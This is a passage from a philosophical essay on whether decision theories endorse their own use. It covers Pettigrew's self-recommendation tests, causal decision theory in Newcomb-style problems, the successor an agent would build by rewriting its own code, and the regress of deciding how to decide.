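The first expression is lowest when *x* = *p*, so every credence endorses itself. The second is a straight line in *x*, so it is lowest at one end, which is why a credence of 0.6 recommends certainty by that measure. By absolute error, only credences of 0, ½ and 1 endorse themselves, and ½ does so only because every alternative ties with it. Carnap's measure also squares the errors but averages them over samples the reasoner did not draw, which stops most λ-methods from endorsing themselves.

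Statisticians call a measure "proper" if every credence endorses itself under it. The sensible credence of 0.6 passes the test under such a measure, but so does a foolish one. A person who gives the same coin a 1% chance of landing heads expects a squared error of only 0.0099 from her own credence and more from any other. The test therefore rejects no credence if we use a proper measure, and it may reject sensible ones if we use another kind.

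### Asking a theory of choice about itself

Theories of choice are measured by the reasoner's own utilities, so there is less room to adjust the measure. Pettigrew therefore hoped that judging theories by their results would settle disputes that appeals to intuition had left unresolved. One such dispute concerns the Independence Axiom, which requires that if you prefer one option to another, you still prefer it when there is some chance that both will be replaced by the same third option. Expected utility theory satisfies the axiom. Many people find the axiom obvious, though many have preferences that violate it.

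Philosophers already had one way to judge a theory by its results: describing a sequence of choices in which its users do badly. Pettigrew's example is Maximin, the rule of taking the option whose worst outcome is best. A user of Maximin first chooses between 1 unit of utility for certain and a gamble that gives 3 units if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. She takes the certain unit. She then chooses between 1 unit for certain and a gamble that gives 3 if it stays dry and nothing otherwise, and she takes the certain unit again. Her total is 2, but the two gambles together would have given her 3 whatever the weather.

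Pettigrew thinks the example proves little by itself. A tool that works badly in one situation may make up for it in others, so we need to weigh its bad results against its good ones. But decision theories disagree about how to weigh possible results. He therefore uses the theory being judged to do the weighing, to avoid assuming that it is wrong.

This leads to the large decision problem described earlier. Its options can be written as strategies, each of which names one option to pick from every problem *D* that the reasoner might face. If μ(*D*) is her probability of facing *D*, the expected utility of a strategy *s* is:

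EU(*s*) = the sum, over all problems *D*, of μ(*D*) × EU(the option *s* picks in *D*)

A strategy's expected utility is a sum with one term for each decision problem an agent might face, and changing what the strategy picks in one problem doesn't affect the other terms. The best strategy therefore picks the option with the highest expected utility in every problem, which is also what expected utility theory recommends when she faces that problem. Pettigrew and colleagues prove that any strategy with a positive probability of picking an inferior option has a strictly lower expected utility than the best strategy. The result holds even if being offered a particular problem tells her something about the world, provided she updates her credences on it. But it assumes that her choice has no bearing on the state of the world, which is false in the cases causal decision theory was designed for.

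### Caution that depends on the rest of the gamble

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows for caution. To value an option, a person starts with its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. The weight is *R*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well and *R* is a function that represents her attitude to risk. If *R*(*p*) = *p*, the theory is the same as expected utility theory. If *R*(*p*) = *p*², she gives less weight to the better outcomes.

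Pettigrew gives the example of a person with *R*(*p*) = *p*² who can either take 1 unit of utility for certain or toss a fair coin for 3 units or nothing. She values the toss at 0 + 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, so she takes the certain unit. Someone who uses expected utility theory values the toss at 1.5, so they choose the toss.

Now suppose the cautious person must leave instructions for a friend. There is a 50% chance that the friend will be offered this choice on her behalf. Otherwise, the cautious person receives 3.

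| Instruction | Possible results | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| Take the certain unit | 1 (50%), 3 (50%) | 1 + 0.5² × 2 = 1.50 |
| Toss the coin | 0 (25%), 3 (75%) | 0 + 0.75² × 3 ≈ 1.69 |

She will tell her friend to toss the coin, although she would take the certain unit if she faced the choice herself. The same reversal happens whenever the chance of an offer is below 80%. Her theory applies the weights to all the results she might get, so the value of an option depends partly on what she would receive if no offer came. With expected utility, the 3 units she might receive anyway add the same amount to both rows.

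Examples like this might depend on carefully chosen expectations, so Pettigrew tried a broad set of them. He assumed that the person will face a choice between two options, each with a utility between 0 and 1 in each of two states, and that all such problems are equally likely. He tested risk functions of the form *p*ᵐ, with *m* from 0.5 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and found that only *m* = 1, which is expected utility theory, endorsed itself. Pettigrew and colleagues later repeated the test for nine different credences and 25 ways of distributing the utilities, one of which was Pettigrew's original assumption. Every risk-weighted theory they tried ranked some other risk function above its own, but they have no general proof.

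In Pettigrew's calculations with a credence of 0.3, a person whose exponent is 2 prefers exponents between 1.2 and 2 to her own, but she does not prefer expected utility theory. A person whose exponent is 1.5 prefers exponents between 1.05 and 1.5. So someone who kept following the advice might move step by step towards expected utility theory without ever wanting to adopt it outright. The blog post *More on self-recommending decision theories* reports that both risk-averse and risk-seeking people prefer less extreme attitudes in this way.

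This drift is weak evidence for expected utility theory, because the λ-methods also drifted, step by step, towards certainty after a single draw. The drift also depends on which problems the person expects to face. When Pettigrew assumed that the person would be offered a bet at an unknown price, the person preferred an exponent of 2.1 to her own exponent of 2 for several distributions of the price, so her theory recommended slightly more caution.

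### When the probabilities themselves are uncertain

On the imprecise view, a reasoner may have a set of probabilities for a claim instead of a single one, for instance every probability of rain between 40% and 60%. She then needs a rule for choosing between options when different probabilities in the set favour different ones.

One such rule, Γ-Maximin, compares options by their lowest expected utility across the set. Pettigrew and colleagues test it on a version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball. The reasoner will face a choice either between A and B or between C and D, with equal probability.

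| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £1 | £11 | £1 |
| C | £11 | £1 | £11 |
| D | £0 | £10 | £10 |
| Average of A and D | £5 | £5 | £5 |
| Average of B and C | £6 | £6 | £6 |

A has an expected value of £3.33, while B's could be as low as £1 if the urn has no black balls. D has an expected value of £6.67, while C's could be as low as £4.33 if the urn has no yellow balls. By Γ-Maximin she will therefore pick A if offered the first choice and D if offered the second. Many people have these preferences. But before she knows which choice she will be offered, planning to pick A or D gives her an average of £5 whatever the colour of the ball, and planning to pick B or C gives her £6. Γ-Maximin therefore recommends planning to pick B or C, the opposite of what she will do in both cases. She cannot justify the reversal by pointing to the unknown proportions, because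 they do not affect either plan's average.

In his 2023 draft, Pettigrew tested six rules for choosing with imprecise probabilities and found that only one always endorsed itself. An agent who follows that rule maximises expected utility using the midpoint of her set of probabilities, so in practice she chooses as she would with a single probability. His later paper with Campbell-Moore and Konek is more favourable to two of the other rules, E-Admissibility and Maximality. E-Admissibility permits an option if at least one probability in the set gives it the highest expected utility. Maximality is more lenient and excludes an option only if some single alternative has higher expected utility under every probability in the set.

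Both rules permit a person to pick one probability from her set and use it in every problem, so neither rule excludes every way of following itself, but they can exclude some. Suppose a woman takes two probabilities of rain seriously, 60% and 40%. She is equally likely to be offered a choice between £10 for certain and £20 if it rains, or a choice between £10 for certain and £20 if it stays dry. Both options are permissible in either problem, so she might decide to toss a coin. Under both probabilities, tossing the coin gives her an expected £10. But if the chance of rain is 60%, she can expect £11 by betting on rain and refusing to bet on dry weather, and if it is 40%, she can expect £11 by doing the reverse. Tossing the coin is not the best plan under either probability, so E-Admissibility excludes it, although the rule permits every option the coin might select.

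Maximality permits the coin here, because no single plan is better than the coin under both probabilities. However, Pettigrew and colleagues prove that maximality also excludes random picking if the reasoner has a precise and sufficiently broad set of expectations about future problems. It then permits only the strategies of someone who maximises expected utility with one probability from the set. They ask how this differs from a more permissive expected utility theory, in which the evidence allows several precise credences and a person may adopt any of them.

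An advocate of E-Admissibility can reply that the rule promotes coordination between choices, whereas a person who refuses both bets, or picks at random, has settled similar questions in different ways. This reply makes the theory consistent, but the woman will face only one of the two problems, and it is unclear what she gains by matching her choice to one she will never make. Bradley (2018), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, had already concluded from a different kind of case that an adequate imprecise rule had yet to be found.

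The rules for a person with no probabilities do much better on the test. Pettigrew shows that Maximin endorses itself, because the person using it might face a problem in which every option yields nothing. Every decision theory then has the same worst outcome, so Maximin ties with all its rivals. Maximax, which looks only at the best outcome, passes for a similar reason, and so do Leonid Hurwicz's compromises between the two. All these rules still pass if we add a clause excluding any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Buchak's theory therefore fails because it is moderately cautious, but Maximin, the most cautious rule, passes even though its user settled for 2 units in the weather example when she could have had 3.

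### How a defender can answer

Pettigrew and colleagues argue that risk-weighted theory applies to choices of strategy as well as ordinary choices, because its proponents present it as a theory of all choices. Its recommendations depend only on probabilities and utilities, which can be the same for a strategy and an ordinary gamble. The instructions to the friend in the last example could be replaced by two lottery tickets. A defender who wanted to limit the theory to ordinary choices would have to explain why it covers a gamble but not a strategy with the same probabilities and utilities.

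Another answer is to change how the person learns. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow point out that several standard arguments for Bayesian updating assume that rational people maximise expected utility, so someone who rejects that assumption need not accept the updating rule. She could instead revise her credences in whatever way makes her later choice agree with her earlier plan. In the coin example, she would have to become at least 58% confident of winning the toss on learning that her friend has been offered it, because 3 × 0.58² is just over 1. She would have to do this even though the offer has no connection with the coin. Pettigrew and colleagues accept that this avoids the conflict, but call it "a significant bullet to bite".

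A defender might also say that she doesn't have the expectations that make her theory recommend a rival. If she is certain which problem she will face, her theory endorses itself, as any theory would. Pettigrew and colleagues compare this with a reply to Dutch book arguments, in which a bookmaker exploits a person whose credences break the rules of probability. The person can say that she will never meet such a bookmaker, and the usual answer is that the possibility is enough to reveal an inconsistency. They don't rest their case on that answer, so the wider calculations matter to it. Those calculations make the defender's reply less plausible, but without a general theorem she can still look for reasonable expectations under which her theory endorses itself.

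The more fundamental disagreement is about the Independence Axiom. Pettigrew and colleagues show that, with some mild additional assumptions, any theory that violates the axiom undermines itself under some expectations. Defenders of risk-weighted theory already reject the axiom because they think a rational person may care about the overall spread of her possible results. They can say that the person leaving instructions and the person facing the offer choose differently because they face different spreads. The test would then restate an axiom they already reject, and the debate would return to the stalemate that Pettigrew wanted to escape.

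But the defender must still accept that the cautious person in the example would pay to prevent herself from following her own theory later. She values tossing the coin at about 1.69 and taking the certain unit at 1.50, so she would pay up to 0.19 units. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to change what he wanted, but her tastes stay the same, and she learns nothing about the coin between giving her instructions and facing the choice. She could avoid the payment by sticking to her plan, but then she would no longer be using the procedure that failed the test, which weighs each choice afresh when it arrives.

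### Theories that are correct but too slow

Pettigrew also argues more directly that a self-undermining theory cannot be correct. A correct theory permits exactly the options that are rational, so if it forbids its own use, using it is irrational. But it cannot be irrational to use a theory that is always right about what is rational, so no correct theory forbids its own use.

He considers the objection that a correct theory might be too complicated for anyone to apply, in which case it could well be irrational to try. He replies that he is discussing ideal agents, who always manage to pick an option their theory permits. Pettigrew and colleagues likewise set aside theories that take substantial resources to use, that people are likely to misapply, or that are impossible to follow. This restriction is fair for their purposes, because Buchak's theory and Γ-Maximin undermine themselves even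 when using them takes no resources or effort. But it also means that their argument doesn't cover bounded reasoners.

Suppose the investor from the first section needs a full day to calculate the expected utility of every share she could buy, and she values the day at £200. The calculation would earn her £150 more than buying an index fund, which takes no time. Expected utility theory therefore recommends the rule of buying an index fund over the full calculation. If the calculation is her decision procedure, it undermines itself, and she should follow Lewis's advice and switch. But this is no evidence against expected utility theory as an account of which choice is best, since she relied on the theory when she decided to switch.

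Her new procedure is also a difficulty for the claim that every good procedure endorses itself. "Buy the index fund" is a rule about investments and gives no estimates for procedures, so it neither endorses nor undermines itself. It may still be the best rule she could use. We could say it passes because she would endorse it if she did the full calculation, but then the endorsement comes from a different procedure, which she can't use often.

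Lewis's own example raises a similar difficulty. The self-endorsing λ depends on the sample, so a reasoner who insisted on using it would have to solve a cubic equation after each draw, whereas Laplace's rule takes a single division. For the woman with eight red balls and two white ones, using the self-endorsing λ only changes the estimate from 75% to 74%. If she places any value on her time, she should keep Laplace's rule, even though it is self-undermining.

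## What does it show that causal decision theory would replace itself?

The investor's full calculation undermined itself because it took a day. Causal decision theory can undermine itself even when thinking is instant and free. It is the standard form of expected utility theory in academic philosophy, and a person who follows it judges each option by what taking it would cause. She treats everything her choice cannot affect, including the past, as fixed. Evidential decision theory, its main rival, also counts what her choice would indicate about things it does not cause. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes both theories as one formula:

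EU(*a*) = the sum, over all possibilities *w*, of cr(*w* : *a*) × *u*(*w*)

Here *u*(*w*) is the value of possibility *w*. In the evidential theory, cr(*w* : *a*) is the probability of *w* given that she takes option *a*. In the causal theory, it is roughly the probability that *w* would come about if she took *a*.

### Newcomb's problem

The two theories disagree in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. A woman faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the closed one. Yesterday a predictor guessed what she would do, and he put the million in the closed box only if he expected her to leave the open one. He is right about 99% of the people who take both boxes and 99% of the people who take only the closed one.

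Suppose she thinks the million is there with probability *q*. Taking only the closed box is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. Nothing she does now can change what the predictor did yesterday, so causal decision theory recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because her choice is good evidence about his prediction.

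Now go back to last week, before the prediction, and suppose she can settle in advance how she will choose. The two dispositions have these expected values:

- taking one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- taking both: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

The predictor responds to her disposition, so changing it last week would have changed what he was likely to put in the box. Because causal decision theory counts this as an effect of her choice, last week it recommended installing a successor that takes one box, and she would have paid up to $979,000 to do so. Today, the same successor would only lose her the $1,000 in the open box, so she would pay up to $1,000 to avoid becoming a one-boxer. Her tastes and her opinion of the predictor have not changed, but he has already made his prediction and she can no longer affect it.

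The one-box disposition is worth more than the two-box disposition whenever the predictor's accuracy, *a*, is above 50.05%, because *a* × $1,000,000 is then greater than (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Pettigrew's proof that expected utility theory endorses itself does not cover this case, because the way the agent would choose helps determine whether the closed box is full.

### The successor it would build

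Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, work out what a causal agent would turn itself into if it could rewrite its own code. Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and an exact copy of it. Each cares only about its own payoff:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The agent can rewrite itself at time 1. Someone copies it at time 2, the agent and its copy can each rewrite themselves at time 3, and they play at time 4. Whatever the agent writes into its code at time 1 will end up in both players. A rule to cooperate will earn it 2 and a rule to defect will earn it 1, so it installs the rule to cooperate.

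If it misses that chance, it will not take the second one. At time 3 the copy already exists, and a causal agent treats the copy's choice as outside its control. If the copy will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Both players reason this way, so both defect and get 1. They run the same program on the same information, so their choices had to match, but a causal agent ignores this connection because neither choice causes the other.

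The best successor by the agent's estimates at time 1 is a procedure, often called son-of-CDT, that will always do what would have been best to plan at time 1. Suppose someone copies a causal agent on Monday, the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, and someone copies it again on Wednesday. The rewritten agent will cooperate with Wednesday's copy, because Tuesday's rewrite determined how that copy would play. It will defect against Monday's copy, which the rewrite could not affect. If Monday's copy had the same opportunity to rewrite itself, it will have reasoned the same way, so each will get 1 when they could have had 2 by cooperating.

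Son-of-CDT endorses itself. On Thursday it will still judge any proposed rewrite by what would have been the best plan on Tuesday, and by that standard it is already the best procedure, so it will reject a change that would make it cooperate with Monday's copy. An agent that had always treated the choices of identical programs as one choice would also endorse itself, but it would cooperate with both copies. The procedure at which an agent stops rewriting itself therefore depends on the procedure it started with, as in the invented table of A, B and C. In this case it also depends on the date of the rewrite, because a causal agent that had rewritten itself on Sunday would cooperate with both copies.

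Soares and Fallenstein show that the starting point can be expensive. In their "Retro Blackmail" problem, an AI system has made a fortune on the stock market, and an honest researcher who is a perfect predictor has a copy of its original code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident the system will pay. Before he decides, the system can rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay.

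A causal agent would not rewrite its code to refuse to pay. The researcher bases his prediction on the original code, which the agent can no longer affect, so the agent estimates that a rewrite would not make the virus any less likely and would only turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects his money. Depending on how the agent models the situation, it might even pay $49 million to stop someone from giving it the ability to refuse. An agent that regarded its decision and the researcher's prediction as two results of the same program would rewrite itself to refuse. The researcher would foresee that and not release the virus, so the agent would lose nothing.

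Son-of-CDT cooperates less widely than it might seem to. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed this in 2019 in the comments on *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. Bensinger imagined a woman who adopts son-of-CDT at 20. He thought she would coordinate her vote with people whose thinking grew similar to hers during a summer together after her birthday, but not with the friends she grew up with, and he considered the distinction arbitrary. Garfinkel doubted that she would coordinate with either group, because changing her own rule would not change how anyone else voted. Garfinkel seems to be right, unless the others can see the change or learn from it. Similarity that arises after the rewrite is not enough, because the rewrite has to influence what the other party does,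 as Tuesday's rewrite influenced Wednesday's copy.

### Choosing a decision theory for a whole life

Skyrms raised the general problem in 1982. He called a sequence of decision problems a "world", and the choice of a decision theory for the whole sequence the "world decision problem". He observed that a rule might recommend a conflicting rule for some worlds and itself for others. Meacham turned this into a definition much like the one Pettigrew later used: a decision rule recommends itself, given a person's beliefs and values, if the strategies its followers carry out are among those the rule ranks highest.

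Some failures of this test don't count against a person's decision theory. A woman who knows that a coin landed heads, but expects to forget it before she can bet, would prefer a successor that always bets on heads. An alcoholic who enjoys the company at a bar, but stays at home because he expects to drink, would prefer a successor that goes there and doesn't drink. Meacham therefore sets such cases aside, along with those of people who expect their values to change. He finds that neither causal nor evidential decision theory always recommends itself in the remaining cases.

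In his example for causal decision theory, which involves no predictor, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Accepting one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so Eve, following causal decision theory, accepts every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. A strategy of stopping after 100 pieces would have given her almost 1, so causal decision theory ranks it above the strategy its followers carry out.

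The woman could not escape the problem by becoming an evidential decision theorist, because the evidential theory also fails if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Once she can see the money, her choice gives her no further evidence about it, so the evidential theory also recommends taking both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so the woman will probably leave with $1,000. Before the prediction, the same theory would have recommended a rule of taking one box whatever she saw.

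Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that Eve's trouble is that she can't bind herself. If she could irrevocably commit to taking 100 pieces, causal decision theory would let her do so. They concluded that examples like hers are no objection to the theory. Meacham replies that this amounts to saying Eve would do well in a different situation. Knowing everything would help her too, but nobody thinks that excuses a theory's bad advice to ignorant people.

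He also describes "cohesive decision theory", a rule that does not require the ability to commit oneself in advance. A person following it works out which strategy had the highest expected utility according to her initial beliefs, then does what that strategy prescribes for her present situation, which is what she would have bound herself to do.

Binding does not always help a causal agent. If the predictor made his prediction before the woman was born, nothing she does can affect it, so even with unlimited power to bind herself, she will take both boxes and probably get $1,000. A causal version of Meacham's rule has the same limitation, and Soares and Fallenstein find that choosing whole strategies in advance does not protect a causal agent from Retro Blackmail. They think the agent must also reason as if it were choosing the output of its algorithm everywhere the algorithm runs, an idea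 they credit to Yudkowsky in 2010 and, independently, to Wolfgang Spohn. Updateless decision theory combines this idea with choosing strategies in advance.

Nobody had a satisfactory account of that second change when they wrote. The agent has to consider what would be true if its algorithm gave an output that it does not give, and that supposition is mathematically false. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. By that standard, if the algorithm recommended taking both boxes, the closed box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars. So the rivals that would do better than son-of-CDT are less well defined than it is.

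Spohn (2012) argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that a causal theorist can justify taking only one box in Newcomb's problem if her model includes how her beliefs, desires and intentions cause her actions. If he is right, the problem is a weaker example of a theory recommending its own replacement.

### Can a theory be right and still recommend its own replacement?

Bensinger agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the correct decision theory should endorse its own use. He objects that followers of causal decision theory can do well by its own standards only if they can rewrite themselves, but he considers this a secondary argument. His main objection is that causal agents get less of what they want, whether or not they can rewrite themselves.

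Garfinkel answers that "causal decision theory" can mean two things. Philosophers usually mean the criterion that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected gain. Garfinkel thought that Bensinger and his colleagues usually mean a procedure that an agent runs, but Bensinger denied this and said that they too were mainly interested in the criterion. A person can accept the causal criterion and infer from it that she should adopt some other procedure. Similarly, expected utility theory led the investor to stop calculating and buy an index fund. Many utilitarians also believe that people who constantly calculate utility will produce less of it.

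Derek Parfit had defended this kind of position in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called a theory self-effacing if it tells people to believe some other theory, and he argued that such a theory might still be true. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, although the man's actions under its influence are irrational. A causal theorist can likewise say that installing a one-boxing successor is rational, although leaving the $1,000 behind afterward is irrational.

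This challenges Pettigrew's direct argument for self-endorsement, which relied on the premise that using a theory that is always right about what is rational cannot be irrational. Parfit's man would have judged every option correctly if he had stayed sane, and the robber would have exploited him because of it. The premise seems safe only if nobody's behavior depends on which theory a person uses.

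### Garfinkel's two principles

Garfinkel thinks the dispute comes down to two principles:

- **No Self-Effacement:** if a criterion makes it rational to commit to a procedure, that procedure produces only rational decisions.
- **Don't Make Things Worse:** if a decision would definitely make things worse, it is not rational.

The two principles conflict when the boxes are transparent. Before the prediction, the woman commits to taking one box, which is rational by the causal criterion. Later she sees $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in the other, and leaves the $1,000 behind. Her decision is rational by the first principle but not by the second, because it makes her $1,000 poorer. To keep both principles, we would have to say that the commitment was irrational, even though it was worth nearly a million dollars to her.

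Garfinkel gives up No Self-Effacement and defends this choice with a version of William MacAskill's "Bomb" case. A predictor who errs about once in a trillion times puts a million dollars in a transparent box if he expects you to open it, and a bomb if he expects you not to. You walk in, see the bomb, and can either open the box and die painfully or leave the room and live a long and happy life. Garfinkel finds it deeply irrational to open the box, but he thinks it could be quite reasonable to have taken a pill beforehand that would make you open it. The pill would almost certainly have earned you a million dollars, with about a one-in-a-trillion risk of death.

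Bensinger quoted a reply from Abram Demski, who compared someone complaining about the bomb to a gambler who lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour (the odds in the original version of the case). The comparison is a good defence of taking the pill, which Garfinkel already accepts. It justifies opening the box only if we judge decisions by the chances before she looked, and Garfinkel judges them by what she can see.

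Bensinger also argued that a causal theorist loses the feature that made her theory attractive. Son-of-CDT leaves the $1,000 behind too, so adopting it means she no longer follows Don't Make Things Worse, and he asked why she would not then switch completely. Garfinkel replied that his principle is about individual decisions, so it allows a commitment that will sometimes lead to bad decisions if making the commitment improves things overall. Another participant doubted that people's intuitions are so precise, since it sounds equally plausible that a rational person would never do what definitely makes things worse. Garfinkel answered only that his own intuition about decisions was much stronger.

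Another argument against treating single decisions separately starts from a principle discussed in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The principle, which is close to Garfinkel's, is that you should not choose an act if you know it would leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Ahmed argues that whatever motivates this principle also motivates a similar one for sequences of choices. Eve never breaks the principle for single acts, since each piece of apple leaves her better off than refusing it would. But she knows that the whole sequence will leave her 9 units worse off than refusing everything. A defender of causal decision theory has to explain why avoiding the first kind of mistake matters and avoiding the second does not.

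### Who gets more money

Bensinger's main objection is hard to settle because the two sides compare different groups of people. Among people looking at boxes with the same contents, those who take both always leave with $1,000 more. Among all the people who enter the room, those who take one box leave much richer on average. Schwarz, who defends causal decision theory, accepts that the second comparison is relevant to an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build, but he denies that it shows what the agent should do once it is in the room.

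Even the engineer needs to know what the agent will face. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a case called "Newcomb's Revenge". The boxes look the same, but the demon who fills them puts the million in the closed box only if she detects that you would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this problem. If she detects correctly, committed one-boxers get $1,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. An engineer who expects the agent to face one of the two problems, with perfect predictors in both, should build a one-boxer only if the original problem is at least slightly more likely than the revenge.

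A reader objected that real life contains many situations like Newcomb's problem, since people trust those they judge trustworthy, but very few vengeful demons. The reader seems right that such demons are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so they may not need a new decision theory in order to cooperate. An engineer could likewise change the agent's values and leave its decision theory alone. If the agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma valued its copy's payoff as much as its own, mutual cooperation would be worth 4 to it, one-sided defection 3 and mutual defection 2. Cooperating would then be better by 1 whatever the copy did, so an ordinary causal agent would cooperate. A selfish causal agent at time 1 could therefore get its 2 units by installing a successor that had these values and still used causal decision theory. This would not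 work in Newcomb's problem, because there is nobody else for the agent to care about.

### A fault that more computing power would not fix

The causal agents in these examples have no computational limits. Soares and Fallenstein assume that theirs knows everything about the world and evaluates every possible action, so a faster computer would not change its decision to defect. Laplace's rule was worth keeping, although it undermined itself, because the alternative it recommended took more work and was barely more accurate. The same defense does not apply to causal decision theory, since one-boxing takes no more work than two-boxing and the successor it recommends is worth $979,000 more.

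Garfinkel's distinction does not support causal decision theory as the procedure a reasoner should run. He agrees with Bensinger that someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem should become a one-boxer before the prediction. He also expects people on both sides to build AI systems that take one box, and to build twins that cooperate. The two sides would still disagree about a twin that already exists and is choosing how to rewrite itself, because by the causal criterion it should commit to defecting.

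How much a limited reasoner loses by using causal decision theory depends on how often other people act on predictions of what she will do. She can lose even when the predictions are fairly poor. If a copy matches the agent's choice 90% of the time, a disposition to cooperate is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and a disposition to defect is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The disposition to cooperate is worth more whenever the copy matches more than 75% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI system could easily be in this position with its own programmers, who know how it works. Someone whose choices nobody tries to predict, and who faces no problem like Eve's, loses nothing by using causal decision theory, so it may well be practically optimal for her.

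Son-of-CDT is a more troubling case for anyone who treats self-endorsement as a sign of quality. It is what a causal agent becomes when it improves itself as far as it can, and it would still pay the researcher $100 million. If it saw accounts of agents that refused and were never blackmailed, it could agree that they were better off, but it would still reject the rewrite because, by its own estimates, the researcher has already made his prediction.

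## What can "optimal" mean when thinking has a cost?

A causal agent defects against its copy even if thinking takes no time or effort. A bounded reasoner faces a more basic difficulty, which Leonard Savage raised in 1967. Savage wrote that someone who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether anyone could improve the theory by allowing for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

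Say she wins $10 for naming the right digit, and computing it would take $50 of computer time. A guess has a one in ten chance of winning, so it is worth $1, while computing the digit would leave her $40 worse off. Guessing is better, but the standard theory can't recommend it. The theory assumes that she has already drawn every consequence of what she knows, so it gives the right digit a probability of 1 from the start. Under the theory, she should bet on that digit straight away, and computing it has no value because it would teach her nothing. The theory therefore can't weigh the benefits of thinking against the cost.

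The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the problem concerns logical consequence in general, not just π. He also seems to have been the first to discuss what became a common remedy, letting the reasoner assign probabilities to unsettled questions of logic as she would to tomorrow's weather. She gives each digit a probability of 1/10, and a computation rules out the nine that were never really possible. If knowing the digit is worth $10 to her and guessing is worth $1, she should pay up to $9 for the computation. This deals with Savage's bet, provided she knows what the computation will cost.

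### Choosing how to choose how to choose

A bounded reasoner often won't know what her options are worth. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991), the economist Barton Lipman gives the example of a person who can take either $100 or a sum that depends on a given 500-digit number, which is nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She knows the rule but can't tell which sum she would get.

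Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that the number is prime (the figures in this example are invented). The gamble is worth $120, so she takes it if she thinks no further. If she could find out whether the number is prime, she would get $100 in 40% of cases and $200 in the rest, or $160 on average. The test is therefore worth up to $40 to her. But she thinks it is equally likely to take $10 or $100 worth of effort. The average is $55, more than the test is worth, so she should not simply go ahead with it.

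She could look up how long such tests take and run this one only if it is quick. That plan is worth ½ × ($160 − $10) + ½ × $120 = $135, so she should be willing to pay up to $15 to look it up. If she doesn't know how long the lookup will take, she could ask a librarian, and so on. At each level she has new options and the same kind of doubt about which is best.

Economists run into this regress when they try to model people with limited abilities. One popular approach is to assume that a person chooses the best decision procedure, taking into account the time and effort each one takes. Lipman points out that this looks inconsistent. If the best action is too hard for her to find, it is odd to assume that she can find the best procedure. Adding a procedure for choosing procedures doesn't help, because we would then have to assume that she can find the best one of those.

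People do stop, and Lin (2014) describes the problem as explaining what makes it rational to stop at some finite point. In the invented example, each extra level is worth less than the one before, $40 and then $15. Stopping when the next level would cost more than it is worth seems sensible, but working out those values was itself a calculation, and a longer one than looking up the running time.

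A regress is not automatically an objection. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that if intelligent action required planning, then intelligent planning would require more planning, a regress he considered absurd. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that game theorists accept a similar regress when they assume that each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. He proposes calling a regress of decisions harmless if, from some level on, adding another level doesn't change the decision.

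### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman assumes that a person takes whichever option looks best to her. Her view of her options may be badly wrong, but he sees no other way to explain her choice unless she acts on a whim. To predict what a limited reasoner will do, an economist therefore has to describe how all her options look to her, including the option of thinking further. For Lipman, the regress is a difficulty for the economist writing this description, and the reasoner herself doesn't have to work through its levels.

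Let *A* be the set of actions she could take. For any set of options *O*, let U(*O*) be her uncertainty about those options, and let D(U(*O*)) be everything she could do in the face of that uncertainty. Acting at once counts as a procedure with no computation in it, so the original actions always remain in the set. In the example of the 500-digit number, the construction begins like this:

1. *A* contains two actions, taking the $100 and taking the gamble.
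2. U(*A*) is her uncertainty about whether the number is prime.
3. D₁ = D(U(*A*)) adds procedures such as "test the number, then choose".
4. U(D₁) adds her uncertainty about what the test will cost.
5. D₂ = D(U(D₁)) adds procedures such as "look up the cost, then decide whether to test".

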